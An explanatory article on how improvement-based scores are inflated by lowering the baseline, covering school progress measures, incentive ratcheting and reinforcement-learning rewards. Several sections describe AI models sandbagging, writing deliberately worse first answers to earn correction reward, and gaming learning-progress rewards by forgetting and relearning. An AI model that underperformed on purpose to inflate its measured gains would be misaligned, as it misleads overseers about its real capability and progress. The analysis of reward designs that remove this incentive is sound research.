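# How improvement-based metrics are gamed by lowering the baseline, in AI training, AI evaluation and schooling

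## Improvement-based metrics and their baselines

An improvement-based metric is a score or reward that measures how far someone or something has moved from a starting measurement, called the baseline. The metric compares the baseline with the final score, called the level, by subtraction or as a ratio. Examples include schools' progress scores, the speed-up of a program over its older version, and the gain of an AI model over the same model before training. Sometimes the baseline comes from a different group, as when doctors compare treated patients with untreated ones. In every case, the score rises if the later result improves or if the baseline is lower.

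Suppose a tutor earns a bonus for each point a pupil gains between a test in September and a test in June. If the pupil scores 40 and then 70, the tutor is paid for 30 points. If the tutor tells the same pupil to do badly on the September test on purpose, and she scores 20 and then 70, the tutor is paid for 50. She has learned the same amount in both cases, and her June score is the same.

### Why anyone scores the change

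Scoring the level would remove that temptation, but the measured party may not be responsible for much of the level. A school whose children arrive knowing few letters and leave slightly below average may have taught more than a school whose children could already read when they arrived. For this reason, England is building a national measure of progress. Children take a short assessment, the reception baseline, when they start school at four or five, and the government will compare it with their test results at ten or eleven. According to *Information for teachers reception baseline assessment* (2023), the aim is to recognise the work schools do with their pupils, particularly where the intake is challenging. The first progress scores are due in summer 2028.

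The same logic applies to software. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents try to improve a weather-forecasting program, and it reports how much better each agent's version forecasts than the unmodified program it started from. An agent that returned the program unchanged would score zero, whereas a score based only on how well the final program forecasts would credit the agent with the original programmers' work.

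A second reason comes from machine learning and requires defining a few terms. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a scoring rule returns a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make outputs like the rewarded ones more likely. The scoring rule can be a program, such as the unit tests and exact-match checks that Verma (2026) gives as examples in *What Broke & Why*. Fine-tuning is a broader term for further training that adapts an existing model to a task. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators compare AI systems. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines these terms similarly.

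Reinforcement learning that rewards only the level of performance works poorly when success is rare. In group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard method for training language models to reason, the model writes several answers to one question, and each answer's credit is its reward minus the group's average reward. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual group size as 4 to 16 answers. If every answer is wrong and earns 0, every answer's credit is also 0, and the model learns nothing from the attempt. A model that solves a hard problem once in a thousand tries will get all sixteen answers wrong about 98% of the time. A measure of change can detect progress much earlier, for instance when a program passes four of its twenty tests where it used to pass two. Partial credit for the level would also capture some of this progress, but it keeps rewarding the learner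 for a task it has stopped getting better at, which a reward for change does not.

### The other meaning of "baseline"

The group average in GRPO is also called a baseline, but it is a different thing. If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Subtracting the average is meant to make training less noisy. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, go through the standard proof that subtracting any number *b* from the rewards does not change the average direction in which training pushes the model. The probabilities of all possible answers have to add up to one, so an equal push on every answer cancels out. In the textbook form of the method, therefore, a low *b* gives the model no advantage.

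The proof requires that *b* not depend on the answer being scored. (GRPO's average includes that answer's own reward, but Han and Hu show that, without GRPO's further rescaling of rewards, this only shrinks the update by a fixed factor, 7/8 for a group of eight.) Improvement-based metrics violate this condition because the party being measured influences the baseline. The tutor influences the September score, and a model rewarded for improving on its own first answer also writes that first answer. Both can therefore increase their measured improvement by lowering the baseline.

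The two meanings overlap in one case. When rewards are graded, GRPO can give a wrong answer positive credit because the rest of its group was worse. Suppose four wrong answers earn −2, −2, −2 and −1. The average is −1.75, so the last answer gets +0.75. Garg and colleagues argue that this teaches models to favor certain kinds of failure, and they propose keeping the average from falling below the reward for a minimally correct answer. The average is low here only because the model is weak at the task, not because anyone lowered it.

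### Three ways a baseline comes to be too low

If the pupil in the earlier example scored 20 in September when she could have scored 40, there are at least three possible explanations.

One is that she, or her tutor, lowered the score on purpose. This is baseline depression, in which the measured party lowers its own starting score so that later improvement looks larger. It overlaps with what AI researchers call sandbagging, where a model performs below its capabilities on an evaluation, but sandbagging can have other motives, such as avoiding restrictions. Among people, baseline depression is gaming in the ordinary sense, at least when it is deliberate. In Tes' *Baseline 'incentivises schools to do badly'*, Labour MP Lucy Powell warns that, as a possibly unintended side effect, English primary schools would want children to do "as badly as possible" in the first assessment.

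The word "purpose" fits AI models even less well. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) train a language model to answer a question, argue against its own answer, and then settle on a final one. They reward the model for correcting a flawed first answer, and they point out that it can exploit this by making its first answer worse so that there is always something to correct. They had seen this happen in their own codebase. The model doesn't have to plan to do it. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more frequent, so if bad first answers tend to precede highly rewarded corrections, the model will drift toward bad first answers.

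In the second explanation, whoever ran the comparison is at fault. The examiner may have set the September paper in a language the pupil barely reads, and the June paper in her own. The baseline is then a weak comparator, meaning a comparison condition that the evaluator chose or set up to perform worse than a fair one would. In AI research, this can be an old, slow program that a new one is compared with, or an untrained model that the evaluators prompted badly.

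Experiments with people can also have weak baselines. In a randomized trial, researchers assign participants by chance either to a group that gets the thing under test or to a control group that does not. The two groups are then alike on average, so a later difference between them should come from the thing under test, and the control group's result serves as the baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which one group receives an AI system and a structured workflow while the control group receives nothing, so the researchers cannot separate the AI's contribution from the workflow's. Some researchers choose a weak baseline to promote their results, and others do so out of habit. A researcher who spends three weeks tuning a new method and one afternoon on its rival has produced a weak baseline, quite possibly without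 intending to mislead anyone.

A baseline can also be low without anyone lowering it, for example because a pupil had a fever during the first test. One feverish pupil would hardly matter, because others would have had lucky days and the errors would roughly cancel. But they don't cancel if the tutor takes on only pupils who scored under 25. That rule tends to select pupils who had a bad day and miss those who had a good one, so most of the selected pupils will do better next time even without teaching. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme first measurement to be less extreme on the second. The trial guidelines give a workplace example, in which a study recruits low-performing employees, gives them an AI system, and finds that they improve, although part of that improvement would have happened without the system.

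In all three Septembers, the recorded score is 20, so a later score of 70 shows a gain of 50 points, although the pupil's real gain was 30. An inflated improvement score is therefore not evidence of cheating by itself, and a score can be inflated even when there is evidence that nobody cheated. Some cases also don't fit neatly under any one explanation. Control participants who know that others got the AI system may lose heart and try less hard, an effect the guidelines list as "resentful demoralization". These participants lower the baseline through their own conduct but don't benefit from it.

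### Four questions to ask of any such metric

It helps to know who produces the baseline, when they measure it, whether they already know how it will be used, and whether anyone rewards the level of performance as well as the improvement.

England's reception baseline does poorly on the first of these. According to the government's *Assessment and reporting arrangements (ARA)*, a touchscreen system marks some of the questions and a practitioner marks the rest, so the school that will later be judged on its pupils' progress supplies part of the starting score. The weather-forecasting test does better, because the starting program exists before the agent begins. It also matters whether the producer would prefer the baseline to be too low or too high. Marginal risk, the extra danger a new AI model adds to what existing technology already makes possible, is also measured against a baseline, and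 a developer who wants it to look small would prefer a high one.

A British government experiment directly tested whether baseline scores change when schools know what the scores will be used for. In autumn 2014 the government told a random half of 153 schools that an early version of the reception baseline would count toward accountability, meaning official judgements of the school, and told the other half that it would be used only for teaching and learning. The Department for Education's *Reception baseline research* (2015) reports the results for 5,368 pupils. The accountability schools averaged 61.8 marks and the others 64.5, so the accountability schools scored 2.7 marks, or 4.2%, lower. They also had slightly fewer disadvantaged pupils, so one would have expected them to score higher.

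The gap is within the margin of error once one allows for the fact that pupils in the same school resemble each other. By the department's correction, 5,368 pupils carry about as much information as 1,050 unrelated ones would, which widens the margin to 3.5 marks either way. Durham University's Centre for Evaluation and Monitoring later retested 250 of the pupils. If schools had held the first scores down, these outside testers should have found a bigger jump in the accountability group. They did, but the difference was only 0.6 marks (13.0 against 12.4), and 250 pupils are far too few to settle the question. The trial therefore offers only weak evidence of what Powell feared.

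The timing of the baseline test can matter about as much, even when no one misbehaves. Schools give the current assessment at some point in a child's first six weeks. In the 2014 trial, each extra day of age was associated with roughly 0.075 more marks, so five weeks correspond to about 2.6 marks, nearly the whole gap between the two groups of schools. This calculation is rough because it compares older children with younger ones rather than following the same children for five weeks. But a school that tests in week one probably starts from a lower baseline than one that waits until week six. Under the guidelines for trials of AI systems, researchers should take baseline measurements before assigning anyone to a group, so that the assignment cannot influence the measurements. Repeated measurement can also create a ratchet effect, in which this June's score becomes next year's baseline and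 good work now makes the next target harder to reach.

Whether rewarding the level of a score as well as the improvement removes the incentive to lower the baseline depends on which score is rewarded. Say the tutor gets £1 for each point of improvement, so that throwing the September test brings in an extra £20. Adding £1 for each point of the June score leaves that gain unchanged, because the June score is 70 either way. Adding £1 for each point of the September score cancels the gain, because throwing the test also loses the tutor £20.

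Abbasloo and Cheng designed their reward this way. It gives 1 point for a correct first answer and 1 point for a correct final answer. The correct final answer earns 2 points instead if the first answer and the model's own counter-argument were both wrong. A model that gives a wrong first answer when it could have given a right one loses 1 point and gains at most 1 extra, so its total reward can't increase. They still checked the accuracy of the first answers. Averaged over nine benchmarks, it rose during training from 53.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 36.9% for Gemma-2 9B.

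## How much a lower baseline raises each kind of score

Write S₀ for the baseline and S₁ for the later score, each as a fraction of the maximum. There are four common ways to turn the two numbers into one. The difference is S₁ − S₀. The ratio is S₁/S₀, and subtracting one from it gives the familiar "40% better". The normalized gain is (S₁ − S₀)/(1 − S₀), the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible. The value-added residual is S₁ − βS₀. For this one, a statistician estimates from many pupils how much of an earlier score usually carries over into a later one, calls that fraction β, and credits the school with whatever its pupils score beyond it. (Real value-added models also subtract a constant, which doesn't matter while only one school's baseline moves.)

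The table compares an honest September score of 0.5 with a false one of 0.3, for a pupil who will score 0.7 in June either way. The last column gives the June score at which the false September score would no longer raise her measured improvement, in case scoring low in September also lowers her June score.

| Score | Formula | S₀ = 0.5 | S₀ = 0.3 | Break-even June score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | S₁ − S₀ | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
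| Ratio | S₁/S₀ | 1.40 | 2.33 | 0.42 |
| Normalized gain | (S₁ − S₀)/(1 − S₀) | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Residual, β = 0.8 | S₁ − 0.8S₀ | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The scores determine which formula is most sensitive to a lower baseline. Lowering the baseline by one point adds one point to the difference and β points to the residual, whatever the baseline is. The ratio rises at a rate of S₁/S₀², which for a final score of 0.7 is 2.8 at a baseline of 0.5, 7.8 at 0.3 and 70 at 0.1. The ratio has no upper limit because its divisor, the baseline, can fall to zero.

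Unlike the ratio, the normalized gain becomes less sensitive to the baseline as the baseline falls. Lowering the baseline raises it at a rate of (1 − S₁)/(1 − S₀)². With a later score of 0.7, that rate is 1.2 at a baseline of 0.5 and 0.6 at 0.3, and it equals the ratio's rate at a baseline of about 0.6. The normalized gain can't exceed S₁ unless the baseline is negative. It is most sensitive when both scores are close to perfect, whereas the ratio is most sensitive when the baseline is close to zero. If the later score is 0.95, moving the baseline from 0.94 to 0.90 triples the normalized gain, from 0.17 to 0.50, but raises the ratio only from 1.01 to 1.06.

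The relative reduction in failures equals the normalized gain. The failure rate falls from 1 − S₀ to 1 − S₁, so the fall as a share of the starting rate is ((1 − S₀) − (1 − S₁))/(1 − S₀), which simplifies to (S₁ − S₀)/(1 − S₀). The pupil in the table cuts her errors by 40% if she starts with half her answers wrong and by 57% if she starts with 70% wrong. When failures are rare, a small change in the baseline can change this measure a lot. If a system failed 2% of the time before a fix and fails 1% of the time after it, the fix halved its failures. If the evaluators instead measured 4% before the fix, which takes only two extra failures in a hundred trials, they would report a cut of three quarters.

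### A test of the normalized gain in physics teaching

Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, used the normalized gain to compare 62 introductory physics courses whose 6,542 students started from very different levels. The students took a test of basic mechanics before and after the course. Across courses, the average starting score had a correlation of −0.49 with the raw difference, +0.55 with the final score, and just +0.02 with the normalized gain. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two quantities don't move together.)

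Within any one course, a lower score on the first test still raises the normalized gain if the final score stays the same. That last figure doesn't rule this out, because it comes from comparing courses whose final scores also differed. Hake warns that the gain can be "artificially raised" if students don't take the first test seriously. He checked for this by asking instructors, and all those he surveyed thought their students had made a serious effort.

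Hake's main finding was that traditional courses had an average normalized gain of 0.23, compared with 0.48 for courses built around discussion and hands-on work. A university class that started at 48%, the average for universities in the survey, and had a gain of 0.23 would finish at 60%. For the same class to show a gain of 0.48 and still finish at 60%, its first-test average would have to drop to about 23%, on a test where blind guessing gets 20%. Students who didn't try on the first test could account for some of the gap between the two kinds of course, but probably not most of it.

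*A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) argues that the normalized gain overcorrects and so favors groups who start high. It recommends Cohen's d, which is the difference divided by the spread of the scores. Cohen's d may well be fairer to groups who start low, but lowering the baseline still raises it linearly, just as it raises the difference, as long as the spread stays the same.

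### When a low start pays

Lowering the baseline pays when the extra measured improvement is worth more than the bad start costs. Suppose a party earns £1 per unit of some metric M, and also earns £w per unit of its starting level. It has a chance p of being caught, with a penalty of £F. Dropping the baseline by d then pays if

M(S₀ − d) − M(S₀) > wd + pF,

where the first M uses whatever later score actually follows the bad start.

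With no risk of being caught, the difference needs w = 1 to remove the incentive, as with the tutor who earned an extra £1 for each September point. The residual needs only w = β. A ratio is harder to protect because each further drop in the baseline raises it by more. With w = 3, a tiny drop from 0.5 gains the pupil in the table 2.8 per unit and loses her 3, so it isn't worthwhile. But a drop all the way to 0.3 gains her 0.93 and loses her only 0.60. Anyone who checked only small drops would wrongly conclude that the scheme was safe. A model in reinforcement learning changes by small steps, so the outcome could depend on where it starts. The reward pushes the baseline up if it is above about 0.48 and down if it is below.

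With the normalized gain, only the first few points of a drop in the baseline benefit the pupil. If w = 1, lowering the baseline from 0.5 to about 0.45 leaves the pupil slightly better off, and any further drop loses more than it adds. A drop that small looks the same as the result of a bad morning.

Lowering the baseline can also reduce what the pupil learns, for example if she skips the September lessons to make her ignorance convincing. The last column of the table shows how much learning she could lose and still score higher than if she had been honest. Under the ratio, she could finish in June at 0.43, below her true September level, and still come out ahead. Under the normalized gain, she would have to finish above 0.58.

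A falsely low baseline adds 0.20 to the difference, so if the chance of being caught is one in ten, the penalty must exceed 2.0, ten times that gain, to deter cheating.

### When this result sets the next target

The ratchet effect arises when a scheme repeats and sets each new target from past results. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called this way of setting targets "an almost universal feature of economic planning" and modelled an enterprise that weighs a better reward now against a more ambitious target later.

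Macartney (2015), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, restates the model. In each period the worker earns a bonus on output minus a target, and the target is α times the previous period's output. An extra unit of output this period earns the full bonus but raises the next target by α. If the worker values next period's money at δ times this period's, the extra unit is worth only 1 − δα times its bonus, and she stops when the effort of producing another unit outweighs that amount.

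A two-month example shows the effect. A worker earns £10 for each crate she packs above target. Packing y crates takes effort she values at £y²/20, so the hundredth crate takes about £10 of effort, and with a plain bonus she would pack 100 a month. Suppose the first month has no target and the second month's target is half of what she packed in the first. She doesn't mind when she is paid, so δ = 1. An extra crate in the first month earns her £10 but loses her £5 in the second, so she stops at 50. In the second month she has no later target to protect and packs 100. Her bonuses minus her effort come to £625, against £500 if she had packed 100 in both months. Her employer gets 150 crates instead of 200.

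If the job never ends, there is no final month in which she works normally. She holds back by the same amount every month, and Macartney points out that an outsider couldn't tell this from an ordinary weak incentive. Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, describe a formula of this kind used at a Chilean drinks company. Each salesperson's monthly goal is the sum of 25% of last month's sales, 15% and 10% of sales in the two months before that, and 50% of sales in the same month a year earlier. The weights sum to one, so each extra crate sold today eventually adds a total of one crate to later goals. The commission has a floor and a cap, so the simple model doesn't carry over exactly. By the paper's estimate, reducing ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales at the company by 19% on average.

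Macartney points out that when a school holds back its teaching, it also lowers next year's score, because children who learn less this year know less next year. If each point of learning this year carries over as γ points next year, then teaching one point less lowers next year's target by α points and next year's score by γ points, so the school gains only if α is larger than γ. This deters only real underteaching. A pupil who pretends not to know something still knows it at the next test, so faking a score one point lower gains the school the full α.

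In Weitzman's model the planner commits to a rule for revising targets, so choosing a small α looks like an easy remedy. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) thought this commitment unrealistic, since planners mostly don't bind themselves in advance. In their model, a planner observes the first-period output of a firm that may be strong or weak, then sets whatever second-period terms look best given what the planner has learned.

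In an example using their quadratic cost function, the planner pays a firm £10 a unit and charges it a fixed £50. Making y units costs a weak firm £y²/2 and a strong one £y²/4. The weak firm makes 10 units and breaks even. The strong firm could make 20 units and earn a £50 profit, but the planner would then know it was strong and raise the next year's fixed charge enough to remove the profit. If the strong firm makes only 10 units, it earns £25 this year and the planner, having learned nothing, keeps the same terms. The firm can then make 20 units next year and earn £50. Hiding its strength therefore earns it £75 over two years, compared with £50 if it makes 20 units in the first year. The strong firm will hide as long as it values £1 of next year's profit at more than 50p today.

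Their general result is similar. A strong firm hides its strength when the profit it gives up now is smaller than the discounted profit it keeps later. It reveals its strength when hiding is expensive enough, and in between it hides at random some of the time. In some cases, the planner can make hiding more expensive by paying a higher first-period bonus.

A planner that could commit would always do at least as well as one that couldn't, because it could promise to do what it would have done anyway. Freixas and colleagues give several reasons why planners often can't commit: firms may not believe the promise, a successor may not honor it, and writing long-range plans takes substantial resources, especially when new information keeps arriving. A manager's announcement that this year's results won't affect next year's target therefore works only if the strong firm believes he will ignore useful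 information once he has it.

### Baselines that are low by luck

The feverish pupil from the earlier example lowered nothing on purpose, and her case also has a formula. Suppose many pupils take two equivalent tests with no teaching in between. Both tests have the same mean, μ, and the same spread, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is ρ. *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes*, written for medical trials without control groups, starts from the straight line that best predicts the second score from the first. The slope of that line is ρ times the second spread divided by the first, which here is simply ρ, and the line passes through the mean of both tests. Pupils who scored x the first time should therefore average

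μ + ρ(x − μ)

the second time. Subtracting x leaves an expected change of (1 − ρ)(μ − x).

Regression to the mean tends to raise the scores of pupils who start below the mean. If the mean is 0.5, the correlation between the two tests is 0.5 and a tutor picks pupils who scored 0.3, they should average 0.4 on the second test even without lessons. If they average 0.7 after a year of lessons, regression to the mean accounts for 0.1 of their 0.4 gain, or a quarter.

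The formula holds only when the two spreads are equal. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* gives parents' and children's heights as an example where they aren't. The correlation is 0.5, but the children's heights vary more than the parents', so the slope is 0.7 rather than 0.5 and the pull toward the average, measured in inches, is weaker.

When an evaluator picks everyone beyond a cutoff, the group's average distance from the mean replaces μ − x in the formula. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, simulated patients whose medical costs averaged $5,000 and selected the most expensive fifth. With no treatment, their costs fell by $1,417 when the correlation between years was 0.25, by $945 at 0.50 and by $472 at 0.75, almost exactly as the formula predicts.

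The formula fit real data less well. Linden also looked at 118 people in the untreated group of a health-coaching study. The 34 who began with low physical-health scores improved by 8.28 points in three months, while the formula gave 3.38. Linden attributes the shortfall to skewed data, with more very low scores than a bell curve would have. Even with the group's actual starting average, the formula gives only about 4.2. With 34 people the margin of error is wide, but an evaluator who had subtracted the formula's correction would have credited a useless program with several points of improvement.

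Ratios can make this worse because they divide by the same unlucky baseline. In *Real-World Effectiveness of Polymerized House-Dust-Mite Subcutaneous Immunotherapy up to 24 Months*, patients' later symptom scores barely depended on their starting scores (the slope was 0.05). After treatment, patients who had started with the mildest symptoms were on average 156% worse and those who had started with the most severe were 37% better, so a clinic could produce either result by choosing which patients to enrol.

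Regression to the mean also makes it risky to draw conclusions from a negative correlation between baseline and gain. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* gives the general formula for that correlation. When starting and final scores have equal spreads, it reduces to −√((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. The result is negative whenever ρ is below 1, because the baseline is subtracted to get the gain. In Hake's courses ρ was 0.55, which gives −0.47, very close to the −0.49 he found for the raw difference. So the larger raw gains of low-starting courses don't by themselves show that those courses taught better.

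The value-added residual can remove this kind of error completely. If β equals ρ and the statistician subtracts the right constant, the expected residual is zero at every starting score when nobody has learned anything. But the correction is the same for a faked score as for a real one. With a mean of 0.5 and β = 0.8, it predicts 0.34 in June for a pupil who scored 0.3 in September, and 0.50 for one who scored 0.5. A pupil who could have scored 0.5 in September but deliberately scored 0.3 therefore still raises their residual by 0.16.

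## Rewards for learning progress in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the learner, called the agent, often calculates its own gain, unlike a pupil in school. When success at the task is rare, one simple remedy is to reward the agent for surprise. The agent predicts what it will see next and gets a larger reward when its error is larger, which draws it toward places it doesn't know yet. But if one room has a screen showing random static, the agent will never learn to predict the static, so it can sit in front of the screen and collect the reward forever.

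In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent when its predictions improve. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner arrived at a similar rule in 2007 while modelling children's curiosity. *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fournier, Chetouani and colleagues, 2018) describes their work as an independent line of research. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) credits the 2007 work with the insight that improvement is a better reward than current performance, because an agent rewarded for current performance gets stuck in unpredictable places.

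Suppose the agent's error on the static stays at 0.5, while its error on a puzzle falls from 0.5 to 0.1 with practice. If the reward equals the error, the static gives 0.5 per visit forever and the puzzle gives less each time. If the reward is instead the fall in error, called learning progress, the static gives nothing on average and the puzzle gives 0.4 in total, after which the agent has no reason to stay at either. The baseline for learning progress is the agent's own recent performance, so the agent being measured produces a new baseline every time the reward is computed.

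### Choosing what to practise

Adrien Baranes and Oudeyer (2013) applied the idea to skills, using the change in how often an agent succeeds, or competence progress. Fournier and colleagues used their formula to train a simulated two-jointed arm to reach a target. The arm could practise at four tolerances, from loose (0.05) to strict (0.02). Every 1,000 training steps they tested it on ten random targets at each tolerance, which gave a score between 0 and 1. The competence progress for one tolerance is

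cp = |(sum of the latest N scores) − (sum of the N scores before those)| / 2N,

with N = 3. The vertical bars mean that a fall counts as much as a rise of the same size. The arm practised each tolerance with a probability proportional to cp⁴, so a tolerance with twice the progress of another got 16 times the practice. Over ten runs, this schedule favored the loose tolerances for about 150,000 steps and then moved to the strict ones. The arm ended up more accurate than one that chose tolerances at random, which in turn beat an arm that always practised the strictest.

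Fournier and colleagues count a drop in skill as progress because neural networks can lose an old skill while they train on a new one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. If one skill has just dropped by 0.3 while three others each rose by 0.1, practice proportional to absolute progress gives half the practice to the failing skill. If drops counted as zero, the failing skill, which needs practice most, would get none.

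Taking the absolute value also counts chance variation as progress. An arm that succeeds half the time and has stopped improving can still score 4 out of 10 on one test and 7 on another. Under the formula above, these fluctuations alone produce an average cp of about 0.05, while a real rise from 0.5 to 0.8 produces at most 0.15. With signed differences, the fluctuations would average out to zero.

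*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which this kind of schedule responded to forgetting. A simulated robot arm learned to reach a point, push a cube, pick a cube up and place it, and stack one cube on another. The agent used about a tenth of its episodes to test itself. It measured progress on each skill as the absolute difference between its success rates in an earlier set of tests and the latest set, and mostly practised skills in proportion to that progress. Around episode 80,000 of one run, its success at picking and placing dropped for no obvious reason. Because the drop counted as progress, the agent went back to practising that skill.

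That was a single run, and the researchers couldn't produce forgetting on demand, so they also simulated a sensor fault by shifting the arm's perception of one cube after 237,500 episodes. Agents that followed absolute progress took 43,000 episodes to recover 95% of their earlier performance, compared with 78,000 for agents that chose skills at random. With ten trials per method, this is much better evidence than the one forgotten skill, although a faulty sensor isn't quite the same as forgetting.

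### When forgetting pays

Rewarding an agent for the absolute value of the change in its competence is dangerous because the agent is then rewarded for getting worse. Suppose its competence at some skill goes from 0.8 to 0.5 and back to 0.8. If the reward equals the absolute change, the agent receives 0.6 in total for ending where it started. It would receive 0.3 if falls were ignored, and nothing overall if they were subtracted.

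| Reward | Fall to 0.5 | Return to 0.8 | One loop | Ten loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed progress | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Progress clipped at zero | 0 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Absolute progress | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.6 | 6.0 |

An agent that stays at 0.8 earns nothing under any of the three. An agent that learns a new skill from nothing to perfection earns at most 1, so with clipping, ten rounds of forgetting and relearning earn three times as much as mastering something new. Each drop in performance is a case of baseline depression, and the agent can repeat it any number of times.

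Signed differences are safe from this because they cancel. If C₀, C₁, … C_T are successive measurements of competence, then

(C₁ − C₀) + (C₂ − C₁) + … + (C_T − C_{T−1}) = C_T − C₀.

When the rewards are summed, every measurement between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out. If the agent's performance drops and then recovers, the reward it gains during the recovery only offsets what it lost during the drop.

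Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out the general version in 1999, under the name potential-based shaping. They asked which bonuses a designer can add to a task's reward without changing which behavior is best. Their answer was a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′. Φ, the potential, is any function that scores states, and γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step the agent has to wait for it. The discounted bonuses over T steps add up to

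γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to nothing over a long run. The total is then −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. (If the task ends after a fixed time, the final state must have a potential of zero for this to hold.)

The γ in the bonus has to match the one the agent uses to discount later rewards. With γ = 0.9, the loop from 0.8 to 0.5 and back earns −0.35 and then +0.22, which is discounted to 0.198. The total is −0.152, the same as for staying at 0.8 for two steps. If the designer leaves γ out of the bonus, an agent that starts at 0.5, rises to 0.8 and falls back earns 0.3 − 0.27 = 0.03, although it has learned nothing lasting. It would still earn more by keeping the skill, so this error is much less serious than clipping.

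The theorem doesn't quite fit learning progress. Competence depends on the agent's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so these have to count as part of the state. Also, a bonus that cancels completely can speed up learning but gives the agent no lasting incentive to learn anything the task itself doesn't reward. A designer who wants to reward learning itself has to let the final competence level affect the total bonus, as it does when training stops at a fixed time and γ is 1. The total bonus is then C_T − C₀.

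C₀ never cancels, because no earlier step penalizes the agent for lowering it. If the first test takes place before the agent can influence the result, C₀ is a harmless constant. But if the agent can score 0.5 on that test when it could have scored 0.8, it gains an extra 0.3 in reward that no later step removes. The same problem arises when a model is rewarded for correcting its own first answer. Rewarding only new best scores would also stop the loop, but the agent could still gain by lowering C₀.

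Gershman proposes a reward that uses the agent's own expectation as the baseline. The agent earns the discounted sum of its prediction errors, which are positive when outcomes are better than expected and negative when they are worse. The terms cancel in the same way and leave V − V̂, where V is the agent's true expected reward and V̂ is its estimate of V, held fixed while the errors are added up. A pessimistic agent therefore earns more than an accurate one for the same behavior. Gershman argues that the scheme is still hard to game, because an agent that learned slowly in order to stay surprised would also collect less real reward. He also considers a mixed reward, αV + (1 − α)(V − V̂), under which lowering V̂ by one point adds only 1 − α to the reward. Pessimism adds nothing only when α is 1 and the agent earns V alone. The proposal is theoretical, and Gershman doesn't yet present it as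 a practical algorithm.

### Has any agent done this?

CURIOUS used absolute progress, the most exploitable reward in the table, but only to choose which skill to practise, which gave the agent no reason to forget. The policy, the part of the agent that picks actions and that training adjusts, earned 0 when it reached its goal and −1 when it didn't, so forgetting a skill lowered its reward. A fixed formula chose the skills, and it was not trained to increase the progress it measured.

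A rule of this kind can still waste practice. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) warns that an agent with many goals may put its resources into avoiding forgetting when it could be learning new tasks. The survey treats this as a problem of scale. It can arise without any incentive to forget, because if every skill decays while the agent practises the others, some skill always needs attention.

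There doesn't appear to be a published run in which an agent forgot a skill because it was rewarded for relearning it, although one could exist under another name. For now, the loop is a prediction based on the agent's incentives. A similar loop has occurred with clipped progress measured in distance instead of competence. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

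The nearest case involving forgetting comes from the Atari game James Bond. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) examines an agent trained with random network distillation, which rewards it for reaching screens that a predictor network still gets wrong. The researchers computed this reward for the same recorded moments of play at three stages of training. It fell between 20 million and 60 million frames, as it should for familiar screens, but had risen again by 100 million. They attribute the rise to catastrophic forgetting, possibly because the agent was spending more time in an ocean area with a different background and new enemies. There is no evidence that the agent went to the ocean to make old screens rewarding again.

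It would be hard for most agents to learn to deliberately forget a skill and relearn it for reward. Fournier and colleagues used measuring windows of 3,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, which makes a reward 3,000 steps away worth less than a trillionth of an immediate one. An agent that gave up a skill would have to wait at least that long to be rewarded for relearning it, so it would rarely learn to link the two. An agent could more realistically fake the loss. If it could recognize its tests, it could fail some on purpose and pass the next ones, and so be rewarded for clipped or absolute progress without forgetting anything.

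### Teachers paid by a student's gain

Other systems reward one model for another model's improvement. In *SHERPA*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a language model to tutor a smaller one on mathematics problems. The tutor sends up to ten messages. The student then attempts the problem eight times with the conversation in view and eight times without it. The tutor's reward is the student's success rate with the conversation minus its success rate without it.

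The teacher can't affect the starting score, because the student's weights are frozen and it makes its unaided attempts without talking to the teacher. As Xu and colleagues point out, maximizing the expected improvement is therefore the same as maximizing the expected final score. Subtracting the unaided score works much like the noise-reducing baseline in GRPO.

Subtracting the student's unaided score also makes a harmful lesson earn less than a blocked message. The system blocks messages that reveal the final answer or don't suit the way a particular student prefers to learn, and it sets their reward to 0 before comparing rewards. The student solves 36% of the evaluation problems unaided, so a lesson that left it at 30% on a typical problem would earn −0.06. If the reward were the final score alone, the same lesson would earn +0.30.

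Students solved 69.0% of the problems after lessons from the trained teacher, 33 points more than they solved unaided. But students taught by the untrained model solved 48.6%, so the unaided score is a weak baseline for judging the training. The paper's headline gain of about 20 points uses the fairer comparison, with students taught by the untrained model.

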